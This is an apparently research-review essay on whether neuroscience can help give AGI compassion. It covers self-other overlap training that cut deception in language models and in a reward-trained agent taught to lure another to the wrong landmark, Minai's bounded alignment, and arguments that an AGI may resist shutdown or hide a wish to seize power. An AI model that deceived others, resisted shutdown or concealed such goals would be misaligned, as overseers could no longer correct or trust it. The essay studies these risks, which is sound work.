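The training could have reduced deception without making the models care about anyone. A model that has the goal of getting the expensive item should name the room that contains it when asked which room to suggest to itself. If training makes the network represent the question about Bob similarly, the model may name the same room for him. That answer would be honest only because the network had failed to distinguish the two questions.

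The burglar test couldn't show whether a model has compassion in any case, because the honest answer helps a thief. A more informative test would separate honesty from concern for people. Suppose Bob wants to hurt somebody and asks where that person is hiding. A model that had only learned to answer Bob as it would answer itself might tell him, but one that cared about people should refuse.

Carauleanu and colleagues also tried the method on small programs that learn from reward. A blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal, and a red agent that doesn't know follows the blue one. The researchers trained the blue agent to lure the red agent to the wrong landmark by rewarding it for doing so. They then trained the blue agent to have similar internal activity whether or not the red agent was in view, and added a term to the training to keep its movements from changing too much. The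 blue agent then behaved much more like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive, even though it was still rewarded for deception.

This shows that a training penalty on a network's internal activity can outweigh a reward for deceiving others, at least while the penalty is applied. But an agent that ignored the red agent would also walk straight to the goal. The training penalised the blue agent for responding differently when the red agent was there, so it may have made the blue agent less attentive to others, which is almost the opposite of sympathy.

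It is also uncertain whether the effect would survive further training. In the earlier toy example, an agent stopped responding to other people's pain as it learned that the pain wasn't its own. Training for overlap discourages that distinction, but later training that rewarded a model for telling itself apart from others could restore it. Carauleanu and colleagues said in 2024 that the method still needed testing on models that hide their intentions for long periods. They also suggested applying it to the model's preferences and its user's, which would come closer to giving the model a new motive.

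### How far the proposals have got

The more closely a proposal resembles human compassion, the less anyone has tested it. The comparison below includes Edward Hughes and colleagues' experiments with guilt and envy because the researchers put a social motive directly into a reward function.

| Proposal | Mechanism | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton's maternal instincts | An analogy with mothers | None | None |
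| Berg's prosocial algorithms | A plan to find the mechanism in the brain | None | None |
| Byrnes's sympathy and approval | A sketch of two rewards and how to compute them | None, since it needs a brain-like AGI | Possible failures worked out in advance |
| Self-other overlap | An exact training loss | Short text scenarios and a simple game | Much less deception, but no evidence of concern for others |
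| Guilt and envy | An exact formula | Simple games with five players | More cooperation |

Hughes and colleagues could write an exact formula because their programs read the other players' rewards directly from the game. No such number exists for a person, so an AGI would have to work out how people feel, which causes much of the difficulty in Byrnes's design. Training for self-other overlap avoids this problem because it doesn't require estimating anyone's feelings.

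Researchers could start to close this gap with small agents. They could reward an agent based on what it infers about another player's feelings, then gradually give it more power until the other player could neither punish nor help it. They could also give the agent a way to make the other player feel good by force. If the agent kept helping and didn't use that option, Byrnes's optimist would have some evidence beyond Byrnes's own thinking.

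## What each kind of property implies for studying the brain

How much the brain can teach engineers about building a property into an AGI depends on whether competence requires that property and whether designers want it. People are the best working example of compassion, so engineers who wanted a compassionate AGI would have good reason to study the brain. To make an AGI plan better, they might learn more by testing programs.

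### Wanted properties that come with competence

People keep learning all their lives, but a language model's store of knowledge stops growing when its training ends, as Asterisk points out. An AGI that ran a company for several years would do badly if it couldn't learn who its new customers were. Some way of learning on the job is therefore probably convergent for agents with long jobs, though an AGI might do it by keeping notes instead of changing its network.

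Designers also want AGIs to keep learning throughout their working lives, and companies would pay for this ability, so somebody will probably supply it even if neuroscientists never explain how the brain does it. For properties like this, studying the brain is mainly useful for forecasting what AGIs will be like. If they do keep learning, a safety test before release will be a poor guide to how they behave two years later. Researchers can start designing periodic tests now, without knowing how the cortex stores a memory.

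### Unwanted properties that come with competence

We can predict that an AGI may resist being switched off without studying the brain. But people show that an agent with its own plans can still let others interrupt them. Surgical patients let an anaesthetist make them unconscious for hours. Most prime ministers leave office when they lose an election, even though staying would give them more power.

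Researchers would want to know why people sometimes give up control. A patient who accepts anaesthesia expects to wake up healthier, so this is ordinary planning, and an AGI might accept an interruption for the same reason if it expected an upgrade. A prime minister who leaves office after losing an election may be afraid of arrest, or may take pride in respecting the result. Fear of arrest would not restrain an AGI that nobody could arrest. Pride might, but if it depends on social instincts, designers would have to build it in. An AGI could therefore develop the urge to stay in control simply by being competent, yet lack the motives that restrain that urge in people.

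Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, argues that we should not expect complete restraint from an artificial general intelligence, because we don't expect it from well-behaved people or trained animals. He thinks that even a robot waiter would need autonomy, creativity and lifelong learning to be useful. But an autonomous agent is by definition beyond complete supervision, a creative one can think of ways to deceive people, and one that learns for life may lose its "factory settings" for good behaviour. Designers must therefore give up some safety to get a useful agent. The most they can hope for is "bounded alignment", where the agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects.

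The standard is less reassuring for an AGI than for a dog. Suppose an AGI makes 1,000 decisions a day and 99.99% of them are acceptable. One copy will do something unacceptable about once every ten days, but a million copies together will do so about 100,000 times a day.

Minai shows that a useful agent will be able to misbehave, but not that it will want to. To explain why it might, he says any general intelligence needs a drive for self-preservation, which gives rise to others, such as a drive for dominance. However, he defines general intelligence as the ability to exploit an environment on one's own behalf, so the definition already includes self-interest. An AGI that invented solar cells for its owners and had no interests of its own would not qualify, though most people would call it intelligent. Evidence from animals can't settle whether intelligence requires a drive for self-preservation,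 because all animals descend from ancestors that survived and reproduced.

Minai recommends teaching an AGI values in stages from the beginning, as parents teach children. He compares the usual method of training a model on huge amounts of data and correcting its behaviour afterwards to civilising an adult who was raised by wolves. But the stories about wolves in loving families suggest that teaching works only on a learner with suitable innate traits. Minai wants AGIs to have such traits, but leaves open which ones designers could build. His plan therefore needs much the same knowledge as Steven Byrnes's.

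### Wanted properties that somebody must build in

If competence doesn't require compassion, designers who want to copy human compassion need to understand it well enough to program it. They would need to know what information the brain circuit behind it receives, what signal the circuit sends and how that signal changes what the person learns. Knowing that a certain brain region becomes more active when someone sees a person in pain isn't enough. This is one reason Byrnes would happily trade 20 brain-scan papers for one that traces the connections between neurons.

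The programmer might not need to know about every cell. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) uses the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for studying the brain: the problem it is solving, the method it uses and the cells that carry out the method. If Byrnes's formula for turning another person's feelings into a reward were correct, a program could use it without simulating neurons. But nobody knows in advance which biological details matter, so the paper recommends studying the brain at all three levels.

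Resistance to being fooled may be another property of the same kind as compassion. The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an essay by one of the roadmap's authors, describes a program that correctly identifies a photo of a chihuahua but confidently labels it a microwave after somebody adds carefully chosen noise, too faint for people to notice. According to the essay, more data and computing power have not solved this problem, and nobody fully understands why people are so much harder to fool. Programs can evidently become very capable without this resistance, but an AGI might need it if other agents were trying to trick it, so the property could be convergent for agents in that situation.

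Engineers could train a model on human writing, or let altruism evolve as Jane Wang and colleagues did, without having to explain the mechanism. But they would need good evidence that the property would last.

### Traits to leave out

People get goosebumps when they are cold because of a reflex that made their ancestors' fur stand up. An AGI doesn't need goosebumps, and nobody wants it to have them. A programmer writing a reward function from scratch can leave such traits out.

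Unwanted human traits are harder to leave out when copying a whole brain. Mineault and colleagues warn that a faithful copy would reproduce human weaknesses as well as strengths. Copying an admirable person, such as Gandhi, wouldn't guarantee a good result, because the copy would have different experiences, and even identical twins can lead very different lives. Mineault and colleagues propose copying only selected properties.

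Engineers may have to study some traits they don't want an AGI to have. In Byrnes's sketch, for instance, sympathy and spite come from much the same circuit, so anyone who wanted only sympathy would have to understand spite well enough to remove it.

### Why a feature of the brain doesn't show which kind it is

People spend about a third of their lives asleep, but whether an AGI would have to sleep depends on why people do. Perhaps any learner must stop from time to time to sort through its memories. Perhaps living cells need the time for repairs. Or perhaps an animal that sees badly in the dark is safer lying still at night.

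A DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games in 2013 did so partly by replaying its past experiences. Its designers drew partly on the way the hippocampus replays experiences, which often happens during sleep, but the program replayed its own while it went on playing. Replay therefore seems useful for learning, but a learner doesn't have to become unconscious to do it.

We can ask the same questions about any feature of the brain:

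| Why the brain might have the feature | Evidence for this explanation |
|---|---|
| The task requires it | Distantly related animals and programs of different designs have it, and do worse without it |
| Biology has limits | Programs stop benefiting from it when they have more memory, energy or speed |
| It suited our ancestors' way of life | Closely related species that live differently lack it, and people who lack it think just as well |

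A feature can have more than one explanation, and, as the dispute over grid cells showed, the evidence from programs is rarely clean.

The size of the brain's learning areas is a more promising case. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes reports that the telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum, makes up 87% of brain volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 77% in certain parrots, 51% in chickens, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. He concludes that flexible intelligence requires a greatly enlarged learning system. The parrots are the best evidence for this, because their last common ancestor with chimpanzees lived more than 300 million years ago. But data from six kinds of animal can't rule out other causes, and they don't show what goals the learning system must have.

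Machines can also share some of the brain's limits. Neurons use a lot of energy when they fire, so the brain keeps most of them fairly quiet at any moment. Data centres have to pay for electricity, so engineers may design machines to save energy in the same way, although a computer with unlimited power wouldn't need to.

### Which part of the brain to study first

In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Byrnes argues that scientists should work out how the hypothalamus and brainstem produce motives, especially social instincts, long before they work out how the cortex learns. If they understood the cortex first, people would have learning algorithms good enough for AGI and might want to make it compassionate, but they wouldn't know how.

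Suppose scientists are on course to understand the cortex well enough for AGI in 10 years and the social instincts in 15. For the five years in between, people will be able to build AGI but not give it human-like compassion. A discovery that brings both dates forward by three years leaves this gap unchanged and gives everyone three years less to prepare. A discovery that brings only the social instincts forward by three years cuts the gap to two years.

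Byrnes thinks neuroscientists are studying the brain in the wrong order. In his view, nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. They ask how a reward changes what an animal has learned, while he wants to know how the brain calculates the reward. He also thinks the fairly uniform cortex is easier to understand than the hundreds of specialised circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

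If he is right, working out the drives that AGI needs for ability might not delay it for long. Researchers already know a good deal about curiosity, and he suggests that a competent researcher might get all of these drives right after a couple of attempts, though he admits it could be very hard. The social circuitry might be "a frightfully complicated mess" that takes far longer to understand.

Jeff Hawkins also divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that supplies motives, but he draws the opposite conclusion about risk. As Byrnes paraphrases him, the cortex has no goals of its own, any more than a map on a table does, so there is little to fear from copying it. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to stop at the cortex. An AGI that founds companies will need motives, and its safety will depend on the part that supplies them, which Hawkins leaves aside. Byrnes's reply seems right,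 and it explains why people working on the cortex can see their progress as harmless.

Byrnes supports connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons, because he expects it to reveal much more about motives than about learning. A map of the cortex mostly shows what one animal has learned. It shows only indirectly how the cortex learns, just as a trained chess program's settings show only indirectly how the program was trained. In the hypothalamus and brainstem, where he thinks genes determine much of the wiring, a map would show the innate design more directly.

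Even a full map of the brain's wiring would be incomplete, because neurons also communicate through chemicals that the map leaves out. Byrnes suspects that human social drives differ even from those of chimpanzees, so a map of an animal's brain might not be enough to explain ours. In 2023 he hoped for a complete human map in the 2030s if all went well. He now expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in roughly 5 to 25 years, so the map could easily arrive too late.

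### Objections to a clean split

Research on motives could also speed up AGI. Adam Marblestone, who wrote the Asterisk essay, suggested in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals, which help each animal learn what its way of life requires. For instance, rewards for play and exploration lead young animals to practise skills they will need later. A company that learned how to calculate such rewards might use them to train a more capable AI without making it compassionate.

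The split is also less clear in the brain than in the argument. In Byrnes's theory, the Thought Assessors that connect learned ideas to innate reactions belong to the Learning Subsystem. Marblestone points out that fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. Researchers also have to study the learning system that receives such signals to find out what they do.

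Holding back research on the cortex would do little good if AGI came from language models, and it could delay treatments for brain diseases. The case for studying motives sooner is much stronger than the case for delaying research on the cortex. Marblestone thinks that addiction, depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder may be faults in the brain's steering circuits, so studying those circuits could be worthwhile even if nobody used the results in an AGI.

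### What researchers propose to take from the brain

The most detailed plan is the roadmap by Mineault and colleagues. They prefer methods that make AI safer without making it much more capable, and they assess seven proposals. Some of the authors work for organisations that develop brain-mapping technology, so they have an interest in the kind of research that they recommend. The proposals differ greatly in what an AI would get from the brain:

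| Proposal | What the AI would probably get |
|---|---|
| Copy how the senses represent the world | Resistance to misleading sights and sounds |
| Simulate a brain and body from recordings of activity and behaviour | Many traits at once, wanted or not |
| Simulate a brain in biological detail | Many traits at once, wanted or not |
| Scale up mathematical models of human thinking | Better reasoning and social understanding |
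| Train existing AI on brain data | Concepts more like ours |
| Work out the brain's reward functions | Motives, possibly including social ones |
| Use neuroscience methods to look inside AI | No new traits, but people could check what it has |

Only the plan to work out reward functions aims directly at motives. One of its methods is inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring what an agent finds rewarding from what it does. But the same behaviour can fit different motives. A mother who comforts her crying baby may want the baby to feel better or the noise to stop. To tell which, we would have to see what she did if she had earplugs. Mineault and colleagues therefore combine inverse reinforcement learning with other methods, such as comparing species.

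Minai takes the roadmap seriously but considers it too ambitious for now. Scientists may be able to simulate a fruit fly, but he expects simulating a rodent, let alone a person, to be prohibitively difficult. He would copy the brain more loosely, giving AGIs drives and ways of thinking that people can recognise. He hopes people and AGIs would then understand each other better. Better understanding could help people notice when something was wrong, but it could also help AGIs manipulate them.

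Marblestone, who also co-wrote the roadmap, would concentrate on training signals. He thinks AI researchers have largely mastered building and adjusting networks but have barely explored what to reward. He suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts. Prairie voles, for example, usually form lasting pairs, while meadow voles usually don't. Researchers long thought that a receptor for the hormone oxytocin was essential to this bond, but in 2023 Kristen Berendzen and colleagues found that prairie voles without a working receptor still formed pairs. Researchers therefore need experiments to test whether a mechanism suggested by a difference between species matters.

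Brian Cheung's essay on the blog of Tomaso Poggio's laboratory at MIT seems to support the opposite conclusion. Cheung accepts that a model meant to explain the brain should resemble it. But he argues that an AI meant to surpass people should be free to differ, and that we should judge it by whether it produces inventions, cures and discoveries. He calls this difference "beneficial misalignment", meaning a mismatch in how humans and machines represent the world, not in what they value.

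His advice works well for a solar cell, whose electricity anyone can measure, but less well for motives. A compassionate AGI and one waiting for a chance to seize power might produce the same cures for years. To tell them apart before it was too late, we would have to examine how they worked inside or build them in a way we understood.

### If leading AI systems aren't built like brains

One objection to all these plans is that the most successful AI systems draw little on neuroscience. Marblestone himself says this of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. By about 2020, many AI researchers had accepted Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that simple, general methods with huge amounts of computing power beat carefully designed details, including details taken from the brain.

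One reply is that AI has borrowed more from neuroscience than it seems. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) traces a successful type of image-recognition network to the repeating feature detectors that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described in the visual cortex. It also compares the transformer's attention mechanism to the brain's ability to attend to something without moving the eyes. However, a resemblance doesn't show that engineers needed to study the brain to think of the idea, and even according to the paper, neuroscience has had less influence on AI in recent years.

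*Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) reports that larger and more accurate language models tend to match recordings of brain activity better. AI may therefore be growing more brain-like in some ways without anyone copying the brain. But, as with comparisons between artificial networks, some similarity scores may rise just because the models are larger. Similar representations also don't imply similar motives, since two readers can represent a sentence about an injured child in the same way while only one of them wants to help.

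The success of simple methods is best seen as evidence about competence. It suggests that engineers can get many convergent properties without studying the brain. More computing power makes an agent better at earning its reward, but somebody still has to choose the reward. Studying the brain could therefore still help engineers design an agent's motives, even if it no longer helped them design how the agent learns.

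Marblestone concedes that Byrnes's model may be of little use for AI safety if language models are enough for general intelligence. Studying the brain would matter more if reinforcement learning eroded the decent behaviour these models learn from human writing. He adds that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not apply to a superintelligence.

### Where the effort is going

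Several recent plans concentrate on ability. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) present a roadmap from an August 2025 workshop convened by the US National Science Foundation. They want neuroscience to help AI handle the physical world, learn more robustly and use less energy and data. If Zador and LeCun are right that intelligence alone brings no drive to dominate, this research is less risky than Byrnes would expect, but it still won't explain how to build compassion.

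An earlier document with the same main title, *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), also discusses which parts of biology AI needs to perform well and how research on biased and motivated reasoning could help with alignment. The NeuroAI Workshop (2026) has announced a meeting in Montreal for February 2027 on how brains adapt to context and how AI could keep learning after release. The laboratory of Blake Richards, one of the speakers, looks for principles of intelligence common to natural and artificial agents. Such principles could help us predict what an AGI will be like, but if they don't include compassion, designers won't learn from them how to build it into an AGI.

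In 2025, Byrnes also shifted his own work from studying neuroscience to applying what he already knew to AGI. In *My AGI safety research*, a review from that December, he says he expected diminishing returns from more neuroscience after publishing his sketch of human social instincts.
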